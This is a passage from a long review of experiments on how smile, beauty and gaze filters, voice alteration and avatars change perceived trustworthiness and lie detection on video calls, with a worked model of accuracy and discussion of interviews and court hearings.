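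People thought their partner liked them more when the software had increased the partner's smile. The difference was 0.33 points after adjustment for differences between individuals (95% confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.58). They did not rate the partner as smiling significantly more, so the filter apparently changed what they concluded from the partner's face without their noticing the bigger smile. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small difference in the smile ratings.

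To find out whether participants had noticed the filter, the researchers first asked about picture quality, then whether the call had given a fair impression of each person. Finally, they explained that software had altered how some participants' partners appeared, and asked each participant whether their own partner had been altered. Even then, the answers did not suggest that anyone had consciously detected the filter. An interviewer who learned about a smile filter after the call might likewise be unable to say whether it had affected the interview.

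Participants' own interest followed a different pattern. They were most attracted to each other when the software raised both smiles (*d* above 0.55 compared with dates on which it raised one and lowered the other). They also enjoyed the conversation more when the software lowered both smiles than when they were mismatched (*d* above 0.5). This is odd because participants couldn't see their own altered faces. The researchers suggest that each person's reactions influenced the other's.

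There is some evidence that an altered smile changes how the other person speaks. When the software increased a woman's smile, the man she was talking to spoke with slightly higher vocal resonances, which can make a voice sound more positive. The women's voices did not change in the same way. If an interviewer warms to an altered smile, they may ask friendlier questions and get better answers. The filter would then affect what the candidate said as well as the interviewer's impression, so an employer who later read only the candidate's words would still be influenced by it.

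These effect sizes are hard to apply to an ordinary call. The researchers altered every face in the experiment, so the results compare a raised smile with a lowered one. Someone who adds a smile to an unaltered face is making about half that change, so the benefit may be smaller. A job candidate would also usually be the only person on the call with a filter, a situation the researchers did not test.

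A filter's effect on attraction is only indirect evidence of its effect on credibility. People on a date want to know how the other person feels about them, and a smile is a reasonable clue. A judge has to decide whether something happened, so the witness's feelings about the judge hardly matter. People on a date may also want to believe they are liked, whereas a cross-examiner wants to disbelieve the witness. The same smile could even hurt a prisoner who is expressing remorse. The dating evidence is still relevant because it shows that a live filter can change what people infer about someone's intentions without anyone noticing. Testing whether it also changes what they infer about honesty would require a separate experiment.

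### Animated faces and beauty filters

Software can also generate a whole expression from a photograph. Researchers used selfies of 159 Swiss and Indian people to make silent clips in which each person seemed to listen to an interview question. Each person appeared in two versions, one looking at the viewer, nodding and smiling, and the other looking away without nodding or smiling. The 823 observers thought the people in the expressive versions were more competent (*d* = 0.90) and warmer (*d* = 0.87), and had a better overall impression of them (*d* = 1.12).

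These effects are large partly because the comparison is extreme. Few candidates look away with a blank face for an entire question. The clips also changed gaze, nodding and smiling together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Observers found the blank versions less realistic, which may have lowered their ratings somewhat. In the experiment, people responded to a synthetic expression much as they do to a real one, but a filter that adds a faint smile to a real candidate would change far less.

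Beauty filters affect trust more directly. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a popular beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and had 2,748 participants rate ten faces each. No participant saw the same person both with and without the filter. The filter raised the typical face's attractiveness rating by one point on a seven-point scale and lowered no one's. Participants also rated the filtered faces as more trustworthy, intelligent, sociable and happy. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which seeing one good quality in a person leads people to assume other good qualities.

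The filter increased the attractiveness of less attractive people most, so the faces became more similar in attractiveness. Attractiveness explained about 60% less of the variation in trustworthiness ratings among the filtered photographs than among the originals. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could therefore reduce the bias toward trusting attractive people. However, part of the drop may have occurred because the filtered faces differed less in attractiveness, rather than because participants judged them more fairly.

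Whether the filter is fair depends on who uses it. If every job candidate used the same one, they would differ less in appearance, and the interviewer might have to pay more attention to their answers. If only one candidate used it, that person would gain an advantage over rivals who may be just as trustworthy. If the filter is optional, uneven use is more likely, because some candidates won't know about it, won't have a suitable computer or will think it dishonest.

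The ratings also concern still faces, so people could judge only appearance. Herring, Yang and Dainas (2024), in *The Filtered Appeal*, gave people words to judge as well. They filmed a man and a woman, each playing an art student who needed money to replace a broken laptop, and used an app to make three versions of each video that differed in how attractive the student looked. Each of 860 people watched one version twice, rated the student and the request, and said how much they would give.

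Filters improved viewers' opinion of the request, even though the script was the same. The experiment is closer to a credibility judgment than a face rating is, because viewers were also assessing what the student said. They did not find the filtered videos less authentic, and they thought some looked more natural, so someone who expects a filter to look fake may not notice it.

The link between trust and donations was less consistent. For the male student, each extra point of perceived trustworthiness on a seven-point scale was associated with about 31% higher odds of donating (95% confidence interval 5% to 62%). For the female student, the persuasiveness of the request predicted donations, but trustworthiness did not independently predict them. Viewers with a history of giving to charity had roughly three times the odds of donating to either student. The trust result is also a correlation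 between two answers from the same viewer, so someone who had already decided to help the student may have rated him as more trustworthy to fit that decision.

The researchers edited the least attractive version of the female student's video to make her look untrustworthy, with lower eyebrows, smaller eyes and a downturned mouth. Comparing it with her most attractive version therefore overstates what an ordinary beauty filter would do for her. The man's least attractive version was unedited, so his results are a better guide. Participants in the experiment gave away no real money, so being generous cost them nothing.

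### The sound of an honest voice

To find out what makes a voice seem honest, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used software to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and duration of invented words. They then used listeners' judgments to identify which variations mattered. If they had instead recorded people lying and telling the truth, they would have learned only about the voices they recorded.

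Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs of these words. The two words in a pair were the same, spoken by the same person, and differed only in the random changes. Listeners chose the word that sounded more dishonest in one session and the one that sounded more certain in another, a week earlier or later. The researchers then compared the average pitch and loudness of the chosen and rejected words at 12 points from beginning to end, and their duration at five points. If pitch had no influence, the random changes would cancel out and the averages would match. If a falling pitch made words sound more honest, for example, the words judged more honest would on average be lower at the end. This method, called reverse correlation, works even if listeners don't know what they are listening for.

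CNRS's *Recognizing liars from the sound of their voice?* reports that words sounded both honest and certain when they were spoken faster, were louder in the middle and fell in pitch at the end. A rising pitch, as in a question, sounded doubtful and dishonest. A voice's overall pitch mattered little. To test whether the honest-sounding pattern caused these judgments, Goupil and colleagues applied it to new recordings and played them to other listeners. The four studies included 115 people in total, and CNRS reports similar perceptions in French, English and Spanish.

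Goupil and colleagues think the pattern reflects mental effort. Speech tends to slow down and become less regular when someone is struggling to think, and a listener may take that as a sign of doubt or deceit. But an honest witness may also struggle, because the question is confusing or the event was years ago.

When listeners were told about speakers' incentives, such as a reason to deceive, their judgments of certainty stayed the same but their judgments of honesty began to differ from person to person. This makes sense, because a liar can put on a confident voice. The effect of a voice filter is therefore hard to predict in a courtroom, where everyone knows the witness may have a reason to lie. Jurors might disagree about whether a firm voice sounds sincere or rehearsed.

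The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in ordinary speech. Listeners had to choose one of two words, so even a slight preference would show up over hundreds of pairs. The words were meaningless, so listeners could base their choice only on sound. In real testimony, they would weigh the content of an answer as well as a small drop in pitch at the end of a word.

A live filter would also have trouble imposing this pattern, because changing a live speaker's timing is difficult and the software would have to predict the end of a word in time to lower the pitch. Systems that generate speech have fewer of these limits, so a translated voice could carry the pattern whether or not the witness's own voice did. A witness who spoke doubtfully might then sound sure in translation.

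Because each pair in the experiment used the same speaker, the results do not show whether people would trust someone more after software changed their accent. They do suggest a test in which researchers play listeners the same answers before and after accent conversion, keeping speed, loudness and intonation constant. If the software also smoothed out hesitations, researchers could mistake an effect of timing for an effect of accent. They would also need to measure how many words listeners understood. If conversion makes testimony clearer, listeners may find a witness more credible because they understand more of what was said, which is a better reason to believe someone than a familiar accent.

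Of the voice alterations, cleaning up the sound has the most evidence so far for an effect on trust, given how much an echo hurt witnesses' credibility in Bild and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary meeting apps can do this during a call, though they can't change a speaker's intonation.

### Real filters and natural behavior

Most of the experiments most similar to a video call with software-altered gaze, expression or voice did not measure trust. Experiments on trust have mostly used recordings, photographs or natural behavior.

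| What changed | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smile, by live filter (Arias-Sarah and colleagues) | Dating partners | Partner seemed more interested; no trust rating |
| Gaze, by correction software (Sevindik) | Simulated job interviews | Existing impressions grew stronger; no trust result reported |
| Gaze, by correction software (*Scientific studies*) | Job applicants | Engagement rose; no trust result listed |
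| Gaze and blinking, by video editing (*Even better than the real thing*) | A product presenter | Trust rose |
| Appearance, by beauty filter (Gulati and colleagues) | Still photographs | Trustworthiness rose |
| Appearance, by video editing (Herring and colleagues) | Recorded donation appeals | Opinion of the request improved |
| Intonation, by audio software (Goupil and colleagues) | Invented words | One pattern sounded more honest |
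| Natural gaze (*The importance of gaze control during online interviews*) | A recorded introduction | Competence rose; trustworthiness did not |
| Natural gaze (Jelson and colleagues) | Mock interviews | Little effect on evaluations |
| Natural gaze (Shinya and colleagues) | Recorded interview answers | Hireability rose; no trust rating |

Experiments that use natural gaze could underestimate or overestimate how much a gaze filter helps. Someone who stares at a camera cannot watch the interviewer's face, so they may miss a nod, talk for too long or look slightly lost. A filter lets them watch the interviewer and still appear to make eye contact, so it could help more than these experiments suggest. But when a person really looks at the camera, their head and eyelids move to match. A filter that moves only the irises may leave the head tilted toward the notes on the desk, and a viewer may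 find the combination strange without knowing why.

Recorded alterations can also make the technology look better than it would in live use, because researchers can adjust a video until it looks right and discard the clips that don't. A witness using a live filter can't redo a bad moment, and may turn away, put on glasses or rest a hand on their face in the middle of an answer, which could disrupt the filter. In the dating experiment, participants sat in a cubicle with a good webcam and the researchers calibrated the filter at the start of each conversation, whereas a witness at home would use the default settings.

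## Do retouching and avatars make lies harder to detect?

In two experiments with a total of 2,000 people in the United States, Navajas Fernández and colleagues found that retouching and avatars made no detectable difference to how well people told lies from truths, or to how often they believed the speaker. Avatars did make speakers seem less trustworthy, mainly when people saw the avatars alongside ordinary video.

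The clips came from a Miami University database in which 80 people talk about someone they know. Half the speakers are Black and half white, and half are women. The researchers chose two positive accounts from each speaker, one true and one false, each about 40 seconds long. They ran all 160 clips through Microsoft Teams to make three versions of each. The first showed the original recording in a Teams window. The second added skin smoothing, lighting adjustments and a virtual background, and the third replaced the speaker with an avatar. None altered the voice.

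Each participant watched six speakers, three of whom were lying. After each clip, participants chose "lie" or "truth," said how confident they were and rated how trustworthy the person seemed. In the first experiment, everyone saw all six clips in a single format. In the second, everyone saw two clips in each format, which is more like a real call where only some people use effects. The researchers recruited for both experiments at the same time and randomly assigned people to one or the other, so the results are comparable.

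| Experiment and format | Accuracy | Judged true | Trustworthiness (0 to 1) | Confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single format: original | 52.3% | 59.9% | 0.510 | 0.56 |
| Single format: retouched | 51.1% | 58.1% | 0.504 | 0.57 |
| Single format: avatar | 54.1% | 61.5% | 0.485 | 0.55 |
| Mixed formats: original | 54.1% | 59.7% | 0.499 | 0.57 |
| Mixed formats: retouched | 52.2% | 57.6% | 0.477 | 0.56 |
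| Mixed formats: avatar | 53.4% | 57.7% | 0.419 | 0.53 |

### Accuracy stayed close to chance

None of the differences in overall accuracy was statistically significant. With the original clips, people correctly judged 62% to 64% of truths and 43% to 45% of lies, much like the observers in Bond and DePaulo's review. The researchers promised a $2 bonus, which doubled the pay, to anyone who got at least five of the six clips right. If everyone had been about as good as the average participant, 270 to 280 people would have earned it. The actual number was 289, so the participants do not seem to have included a group of skilled lie detectors.

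Accuracy also had little room to fall, because people who saw the original clips in the first experiment were only 2.3 percentage points better than chance. The researchers say they could not reliably detect effects of one or two points. They had doubled the planned sample of 1,000 because early answers showed that any differences in accuracy were smaller than expected, but even then they estimated only a 70% chance of detecting a difference of about five points.

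Combining the two experiments, using their reported standard errors, gives more precise estimates. Avatars changed accuracy by about +0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and retouching by about −1.6 points (−3.8 to 0.5). Avatars are therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy much. Retouching might have removed half of people's small advantage over guessing, or none of it. Smoothing someone's skin is unlikely to do more damage than replacing their whole face, so the apparent drop with retouching is more likely due to chance.

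The format makes little difference to a single decision. In all six rows of the table, a "lie" verdict has a likelihood ratio between about 1.05 and 1.25. A hearing officer who initially put the chance that an applicant was lying at 30% would raise it to between 31% and 35% after that verdict.

### Trusted less but believed as often

In the mixed experiment, the average trustworthiness rating fell from 0.499 for original video to 0.419 for avatars. That is about a third of a step on the five-point scale participants used, or 0.3 standard deviations. It is roughly the size of the drop an echo caused for the boys in Bild and colleagues' experiment. Yet people judged 57.7% of the avatars' statements true, compared with 59.7% of the statements in original video, and this difference was not significant.

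When people saw only avatars, trust fell much less, from 0.510 to 0.485, and the fall was only just significant (*p* = 0.032). This result deserves some caution because the researchers enlarged their sample after looking at early data, which makes a borderline result more likely to reach significance. The fall in the mixed experiment is far too clear for the enlarged sample to explain it.

Compared with the first experiment, mixing avatars and original video made speakers with avatars seem less trustworthy but made no measurable difference for speakers in original video. Navajas Fernández and colleagues suggest that an avatar violates people's expectations of how someone should look on a call, and stands out more next to real faces. They compare this with earlier research on written profiles, in which people became more suspicious of text they thought AI had written when human and AI profiles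 appeared together.

Some participants blamed the speakers for the avatars. One wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars," and accused them of hiding behind anonymity. The speakers had not chosen their avatars or even known about them. A judge could likewise distrust a witness who used an avatar for privacy or because the connection was too weak for video.

Retouching lowered trust slightly in the mixed experiment, by 0.02, and had no significant effect in the first. The two results do not differ significantly, so they do not show that retouching does harm only when other people are not retouched. The retouched clips also had virtual backgrounds, and some participants noticed a border around the person, so the skin smoothing may not be what lowered trust. Gulati and colleagues' beauty filter raised trust, but it also made faces more attractive, and the Teams experiments did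 not measure attractiveness.

The researchers explain the gap between trust and belief by treating the two as separate psychological processes. Someone can feel uneasy about a speaker and still see no reason to doubt an ordinary story about a friend. The researchers think the result fits truth-default theory, because an avatar may seem strange without making people suspect a lie.

The number of possible answers to each question might also explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Trustworthiness had five possible answers and belief had two, so a participant whose certainty that a speaker was honest fell from 80% to 65% would have answered "truth" both times. But if belief had fallen by 0.3 standard deviations, as trust did, the share of statements judged true would have dropped from about 60% to 48%. It dropped by two percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of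 five to a rise of one. Avatars affected belief much less than trust, though they may still have had a small effect on belief.

### Confidence and cues

In the mixed experiment, people's average confidence in their verdicts also fell for avatars, from 0.57 to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means "moderately confident" and 0.75 means "very confident." It fell slightly for retouched video in that experiment too, but did not change significantly in the first experiment. People who are right 53% of the time have little reason to be even moderately confident, so the avatars brought their confidence a little closer to their actual performance.

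After the last clip, participants chose, from a list of eight cues, up to three that had most influenced their verdict. Retouching made little difference to their choices, but avatars changed them considerably.

| Cue | Original video | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and eye contact | 42.1% | 17.2% |
| Facial expressions | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| Body language | 29.5% | 11.2% |
| Voice tone and pitch | 20.1% | 41.6% |
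| Speech fluency | 33.3% | 51.6% |
| Specificity of the story | 29.8% | 37.3% |
| Consistency of the story | 15.9% | 29.1% |

Navajas Fernández and colleagues describe this as a shift from visual cues to voice and content, and they note that truth-default theory might have predicted an improvement in accuracy. They suggest that accuracy stayed the same because participants knew nothing about the people in the stories and could not check anything. But the two largest increases were for tone and fluency, which are part of demeanor. Participants had largely switched from judging how speakers looked to judging how they sounded, and there was no reason to expect that to improve accuracy. These are also participants' own accounts of what influenced them, which may be wrong.

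People can judge whether a statement is true more accurately when somebody tells them which part of its content to use. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, used interviews with students who had either looked for a place to study or stolen a copy of an exam, and who all claimed to be innocent. Some participants judged the statements however they liked. Others rated how detailed each statement was from 0 to 10 and called it true if they gave it 6 or more. Participants who used the detail rating were right 61% of the time, compared with 53% for those who judged freely.

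In the same experiment, some people watched the interviews and others read transcripts. The readers scored 58% and the viewers 55%, but 109 participants were too few to confirm or rule out a real difference. The instruction about detail had a clearer effect than replacing the interviews with transcripts. The instruction may work less well for statements other than alibis, because an honest description of a friend may contain less detail than an honest account of a recent event.

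### What the Teams experiments could not test

If leakage theory is right, replacing a speaker's face should help liars. Navajas Fernández and colleagues treat observers' stable accuracy as evidence against the theory. The result is good evidence that observers were not successfully using signs in the face, but weaker evidence that no such signs exist, because observers may be unable to read them. The avatars also left the voice unchanged, so any signs there remained.

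The lies were also easy to tell. The speakers were talking about people they knew and had little to lose if nobody believed them, which the researchers acknowledge may have weakened any signs of lying. A witness who could go to prison might behave differently, but the studies of real suspects and televised appeals give little reason to expect that observers would detect those lies any better.

The speakers in the database look directly into the camera, so a gaze-correction filter would have had almost nothing to correct. The avatars changed facial expressions, but only as a side effect of animating them, and nobody deliberately made the liars' smiles warmer or their voices firmer. The results therefore cover skin smoothing, lighting, virtual backgrounds and one kind of avatar. They do not show what happens when software corrects gaze, adds an expression or alters a voice.

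Avatars may also improve on those that Navajas Fernández and colleagues tested in August 2025. Earlier research they cite found that people trust an avatar more when it reflects the real person's appearance and movements more closely, so a more realistic avatar might lower trust less. Viewers might also be less likely to notice that the face was synthetic.

Because the speakers recorded their stories before anyone added the effects, the experiments also could not show whether using an avatar changes how people behave. Hiding part of the face may change how much they lie. In *People lie less when they put on a medical face mask*, psychology students competed face to face at telling and detecting lies, and they lied less when they wore masks. An avatar might also reduce lying, or it might increase it by making liars feel safer.

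Unlike a lawyer at a hearing, participants also couldn't ask questions. Good questions should help in any format, because their usefulness comes from the answers.

### Veiled witnesses

Before anyone testified as an avatar, courts had to decide whether witnesses could cover their faces. In several rulings, including the 2013 London ruling on the niqab, judges in Britain, Canada and the United States required witnesses to uncover their faces, partly because they thought they needed to see a face to detect lies. *Less is more?* (Leach, Ammar and colleagues, 2016) tested that assumption.

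In an experiment that Jacobs describes in *I Cannot Tell a Lie*, sixty women watched a video of another woman who either looked after a stranger's bag or stole something from it. All of them then testified that the woman in the video was innocent, so those who had seen the theft were lying. The researchers randomly assigned the witnesses to wear a niqab (which left only their eyes visible), a hijab (which covered the forehead and neck), or no veil.

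In the first experiment, 232 people in Canada watched the testimony and detected lies better when witnesses wore either kind of veil than when they wore none. A second experiment, with 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, partly replicated the results, with accuracy again higher for veiled witnesses. Jacobs reports that people who watched unveiled witnesses did no better than guessing.

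The improvement was small, at three to six percentage points according to Lob and colleagues. They also point out that people did better with the hijab than with the niqab. If hiding misleading facial cues had caused the improvement, the niqab should have helped more, because a hijab leaves the face uncovered.

Leach and colleagues suspected that the veils drew attention to the eyes. In their recordings, liars looked away more often than truth-tellers, so watching the eyes would have been useful. Most studies find no such difference, so the advantage might disappear with other witnesses. Observers may also have listened more carefully when faces were covered, and the researchers did find that observers changed how they made their decisions.

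The choice of witnesses could also explain some of the improvement. Sixty women were divided among three kinds of dress and half of them lied, so each group had only about ten liars and ten truth-tellers. A few especially poor liars among the veiled women would have raised accuracy even if the veils had no effect. The Teams experiments did not have this problem because the same 80 speakers appeared in every format. They are therefore better evidence on whether hiding a face improves accuracy, and they found no improvement.

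The two sets of experiments agree on the question that worried the judges. Neither covering most of a witness's face nor replacing it with an animation made her lies harder to detect. *Deception and lie detection in the courtroom*, a review written during the COVID-19 pandemic, had predicted the same for medical masks and virtual hearings, on the grounds that the face and body show almost no signs of lying. It relied on general research about deception because nobody had yet tested the question directly.

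### Earlier experiments with avatars

Some earlier research suggested that avatars make people too trusting. *Removing the mask* (Campion, Landowska and colleagues, 2017) discusses an experiment by Steptoe and colleagues in which avatars copied a speaker's head movements, and in one version eye movements, but not facial expressions. Observers recognized truths more accurately than lies, by 31 percentage points with one kind of avatar and 40 with the other, compared with 14 in Bond and DePaulo's review. A wider gap suggests a stronger truth bias, or tendency to believe what people say. Another team's avatars, which did reproduce facial expressions, produced a more normal level of truth bias.

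That pattern may not hold, because the 14-point figure comes from other experiments with different speakers and stories. If it did hold, a liar could gain credibility by choosing a blank-faced avatar. When Steptoe's observers only heard the speakers, the gap was 34 points, about the same as with the avatars, so the speakers or their stories may have been easy to believe. The Teams experiments compared avatars directly with ordinary video. The gap was about 20 points for the original clips, while for avatars it was 23 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, so avatars did not consistently increase it.

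Campion and colleagues tested an avatar that a computer rebuilt continuously from live video. Ten cameras filmed the speaker from different angles, and software combined the outlines into a three-dimensional figure and covered it with the speaker's image. Unlike a Teams avatar, it was meant to reproduce the person's real appearance and expressions, although errors could cut off part of the face or make it droop.

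Two university employees with good communication skills gave true and false answers to questions about topics such as their route to work or a sporting achievement. A questioner tried to put them under pressure, in one case by asking why they had not answered urgent emails. The researchers sent each answer through Skype and the avatar system at the same time, then made 24 short clips from the two screens. The 21 observers correctly judged whether the answers were true or false 51.6% of the time with Skype and 48.0% with the avatar.

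That difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two formats were comparable, but the experiment was too small to support this. Judging by the reported test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about ten points with the avatar to a gain of about three. The experiment also had only two speakers. Every observer watched all 24 clips, so they seem to have heard the same answers in both formats and may have repeated their earlier verdicts from memory.

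The researchers also measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain as a sign of mental effort, and found no significant difference between the formats. People who worked harder in one format also tended to work harder in the other (*r* = 0.97), which shows that effort varied far more between people than between formats. It doesn't show that the avatar preserved all the useful information in the speaker's face, because an observer could work equally hard in both formats and learn nothing from either.

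### When liars look more honest than truth-tellers

These experiments all gave liars and truth-tellers the same treatment. Real users can choose whether to alter their appearance, and a liar may have more reason to turn on a flattering filter. Two experiments by Lob and colleagues give some idea of what could happen if only liars corrected their gaze, though the researchers did not test filters.

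From recordings of students accused of stealing an exam, researchers chose four truth-tellers who looked away from the interviewer about 80% of the time and four liars who looked away only 29% of the time. In a comparison set, liars and truth-tellers all looked away about 55% of the time. In the first of two experiments, people who judged freely were right 57% of the time on both sets. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, accuracy was about 58% on the comparison set but only 39% on the set with misleading gaze, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

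The rule about detail helped people but did not fully protect them. In the repeat experiment, those who used it were right 79% of the time with the comparison set and 68% with the misleading one. In the earlier experiment, accuracy with the rule fell further, from 84% to 60%. These participants were told to consider only the detail in each statement, so steady eye contact may have made the liars' stories seem more detailed than they were.

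Something other than gaze may explain these results. The researchers didn't change anyone's gaze but picked speakers who already behaved as each set required, and the liars in the misleading set also told longer and more detailed stories than the liars in the comparison set. Each set had only eight speakers. The figures for people who judged freely, 57% in one experiment and 39% in the other, also differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate.

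Still, the results show why the findings on avatars may not extend to gaze correction. If everyone's eyes point at the camera, observers can no longer use gaze to detect lies, but it was almost useless for that anyway. If only the liars' eyes do, people who trust a steady gaze will be wrong more often than if they had guessed. When Lob and colleagues told a third group to judge by gaze alone, it scored 52% on the comparison set and 19% on the misleading one. A direct test would let speakers decide whether to turn on a filter before they lied or told the truth.

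## Do filters remove noise or enable manipulation?

Observers decide whom to believe partly from cues that reveal little about honesty, and the arguments for and against filters both start from this finding. The argument for filters is that hiding such a cue removes noise, meaning variation in an observer's impression that is unrelated to whether the statement is true. The argument against them is that a speaker who controls the cue can become more convincing without offering better evidence. Both can be right, depending on who uses the filter and what it changes.

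### The case for hiding demeanor

The argument that filters remove noise has four premises: (1) demeanor is a weak indicator of honesty; (2) observers rely on it anyway; (3) in doing so, they penalize honest people whose disability, culture, accent or cheap equipment makes them look or sound unusual; and (4) if software hides demeanor, observers will judge at least as well from what remains.

Strong evidence indicates that demeanor is a poor guide to honesty. Levine writes on his website that people differ greatly in how believable they seem, but that for most people an honest demeanor is unrelated to actual honesty. Observers also find demeanor hard to ignore. When Lob and colleagues asked participants which cues they had used, two-thirds of those who had watched interviews and judged freely mentioned nonverbal cues, as did 42% of viewers told to judge only by how detailed each statement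 was.

After the 2013 London ruling on the niqab, some critics wanted to ban veils in court altogether. A writer in New Statesman (2013) proposed instead that every witness should wear one, because people are much worse at judging honesty from demeanor than they think. Whatever its practical drawbacks, the proposal treats all witnesses alike, so a liar could not gain an advantage by choosing a veil.

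The weakest premise is that observers will make good use of what remains. An experiment reported by the University of Portsmouth (2025) seems to support it. Dora Giorgianni and her colleagues had 120 people either watch and listen to a mock suspect or only listen. The participants had to remember the answers, think of follow-up questions and decide whether the suspect was lying. Those who only listened were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 35% for those who also watched. The researchers think watching and listening together overloaded the viewers.

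Those percentages match 37 and 21 correct verdicts from two groups of 60, which suggests that each person gave only one verdict. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 44 percentage points. A score as low as 35% also suggests that these suspects looked misleading, since viewers who were merely distracted should do no worse than guess. In a much larger review, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who watched and heard a speaker and people who only listened. The Portsmouth result justifies testing busy interviewers again, but turning off the picture is unlikely to nearly double most observers' accuracy.

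### The case against letting speakers control it

The manipulation argument also starts from the premise that observers respond to demeanor. Its other premises are that software lets speakers improve their demeanor whether or not they are honest, that people with weak evidence have the most reason to do so, and that observers won't correct for the change.

People could use eye contact to manipulate others before filters existed. Lob and colleagues give the example of Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos and was known for never breaking eye contact. She persuaded patients, journalists and investors that her method worked, and was later convicted of wire fraud. Nobody knows how much her eye contact contributed. Gaze-correction software lets a witness appear to keep eye contact by turning on a setting, without the effort Holmes had to make.

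*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analyzed more than 45,000 judgments and found that some statements were easier to classify as true or false than others, but found no evidence that some speakers were easier to read overall. Accuracy seems to depend on whether a speaker's demeanor matches the truth of the statement. Observers will believe an honest-looking person whether that person is lying or telling the truth, so a filter that makes someone look honest should improve judgments of that person's truths and worsen judgments of their lies.

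The finding counts against Levine's theory that people detect lies slightly better than chance mostly because a few liars are transparent, since those liars should have stood out as easier to read. If the theory is wrong, there are fewer obvious liars whom filters could protect than it implies.

Liars may not have more reason than honest people to use filters. An honest asylum seeker who knows that her webcam makes her look evasive also has a great deal to lose. Manipulation makes credibility judgments less accurate only to the extent that liars use filters more often, or use more effective ones, than honest people do.

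### A worked example

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. An observer scores each statement and believes it if the score is above zero. Part of the score comes from the statement's content. This part averages 0.25 for truths and −0.25 for lies, with a variance of 1. The rest comes from irrelevant cues, such as gaze and sound quality, which average zero for both truths and lies and add a variance of 3.

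The two parts are independent, so their variances add up to 4. The standard deviation is the square root of that, or 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of truths that score above zero is:

Φ(0.25 / 2) = Φ(0.125) ≈ 55%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. By symmetry, 55% of lies score below zero, so accuracy is 55%. Removing all the irrelevant cues leaves a standard deviation of 1:

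Φ(0.25 / 1) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%

If the irrelevant cues remain and only liars use a filter that adds 0.5 to their scores, lies average −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, the same as truths. The observer believes 55% of both, and so is right about 55% of truths and 45% of lies. Accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. If the filter adds 1.0, lies average 0.75, and the observer detects only Φ(−0.75 / 2), or about 35%, of them. Accuracy falls to (55 + 35) / 2, or 45%.

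| Situation | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Irrelevant cues removed for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only liars gain 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Only liars gain 1.0 | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Only truth-tellers gain 0.5 | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Everyone gains 0.5, same cutoff | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| Everyone gains 0.5, cutoff rises by 0.5 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

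If a filter makes everyone seem more credible by the same amount, it has no effect on judgments once the observer gets used to the higher scores and raises the cutoff for belief to match. If the cutoff stays the same, accuracy hardly changes, but the observer believes more truths and more lies. That shift could still matter in a criminal trial or an asylum hearing, where believing a lie and disbelieving the truth have very different consequences.

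Real filters can both remove a cue and make the user seem more credible. Gaze correction, for example, replaces varied gaze patterns with one that observers like. Suppose gaze accounts for one of the three units of irrelevant variance. If software gave everyone the same gaze and the observer adjusted the cutoff, accuracy would rise from 55.0% to 55.7%. If only liars used it, and the corrected gaze added 1.0 to their scores, accuracy would fall to about 44%. Hiding one misleading cue among many can therefore improve accuracy slightly when everyone uses the filter, but reduce it much more when only liars do.

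But that harm depends on an extreme assumption. If 60% of liars and 40% of honest people used a filter that added 0.5, accuracy would be about 54%, one percentage point lower than without filters. An experiment would need a very large number of judgments to detect such a small change, and the change would matter little in any single case.

### Who chooses, and whether everyone uses it

In nearly all the experiments on altered video, researchers decided whose video to alter, and they altered liars and truth-tellers equally often. The model predicts little change in accuracy in that case, which is what Navajas Fernández and colleagues found with retouching and avatars. Their results support the claim that an equal lift in credibility cancels out, but leave open what happens when speakers choose whether to alter their own video. The nearest evidence comes from Lob and colleagues' recordings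 in which liars kept steadier eye contact than truth-tellers. When people judged these recordings freely, their accuracy was well below chance in one experiment but no lower than with the comparison recordings in the other. People who judged by detail were less accurate with these recordings than with the comparison recordings in both experiments.

The avatar results also suggest that the avatars did not remove all the noise. In the model, removing all of it raises accuracy by five points, but the confidence interval for the two experiments combined is −1.7 to 2.6 points. The avatars could still have removed some noise, because removing a third of the irrelevant variance would raise accuracy by less than one point, too little for the experiments to detect reliably. Participants also switched from visual cues to tone and fluency, which may have replaced one source of noise with another.

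When only some people use a filter, honest people without it may be believed less often. In the model, an honest speaker without a filter and a liar whose filter adds 0.5 both have an average score of 0.25, so the observer believes them equally often. If most people use the filter and the observer raises the cutoff by 0.5, the observer believes the honest speaker without it 45% of the time instead of 55%.

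Some people will have no choice about using a filter, such as a prisoner who must use the detention center's camera. Others will think it dishonest to change their appearance before a judge. Honest people may be more likely to object for this reason, in which case an optional filter would penalize some of them for their honesty.

An alteration can also disadvantage its user. In the Teams experiments, avatar users lost more trust when they appeared alongside people on ordinary video, who lost none. An obvious avatar may therefore hurt the person using it, whereas a filter that makes someone look attentive may hurt those who don't have it. A claimant whose connection is too slow for video could be disadvantaged by the connection and again by the avatar she uses to get around it.

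Better equipment can reduce unfairness without altering anyone's face. The Advocate (2022), a Canadian legal magazine, describes research in which people appeared more credible on a larger screen. In another experiment, an immersive video system reproduced the accused person's size, eye contact and natural sound. Mock jurors rated the accused about as honest and trustworthy as someone who appeared in person, and found his expressions easier to see than from across a courtroom. They liked the accused less over video but thought he was less likely to be guilty, so even good equipment does not reproduce every impression people form in person.

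### Whether observers know

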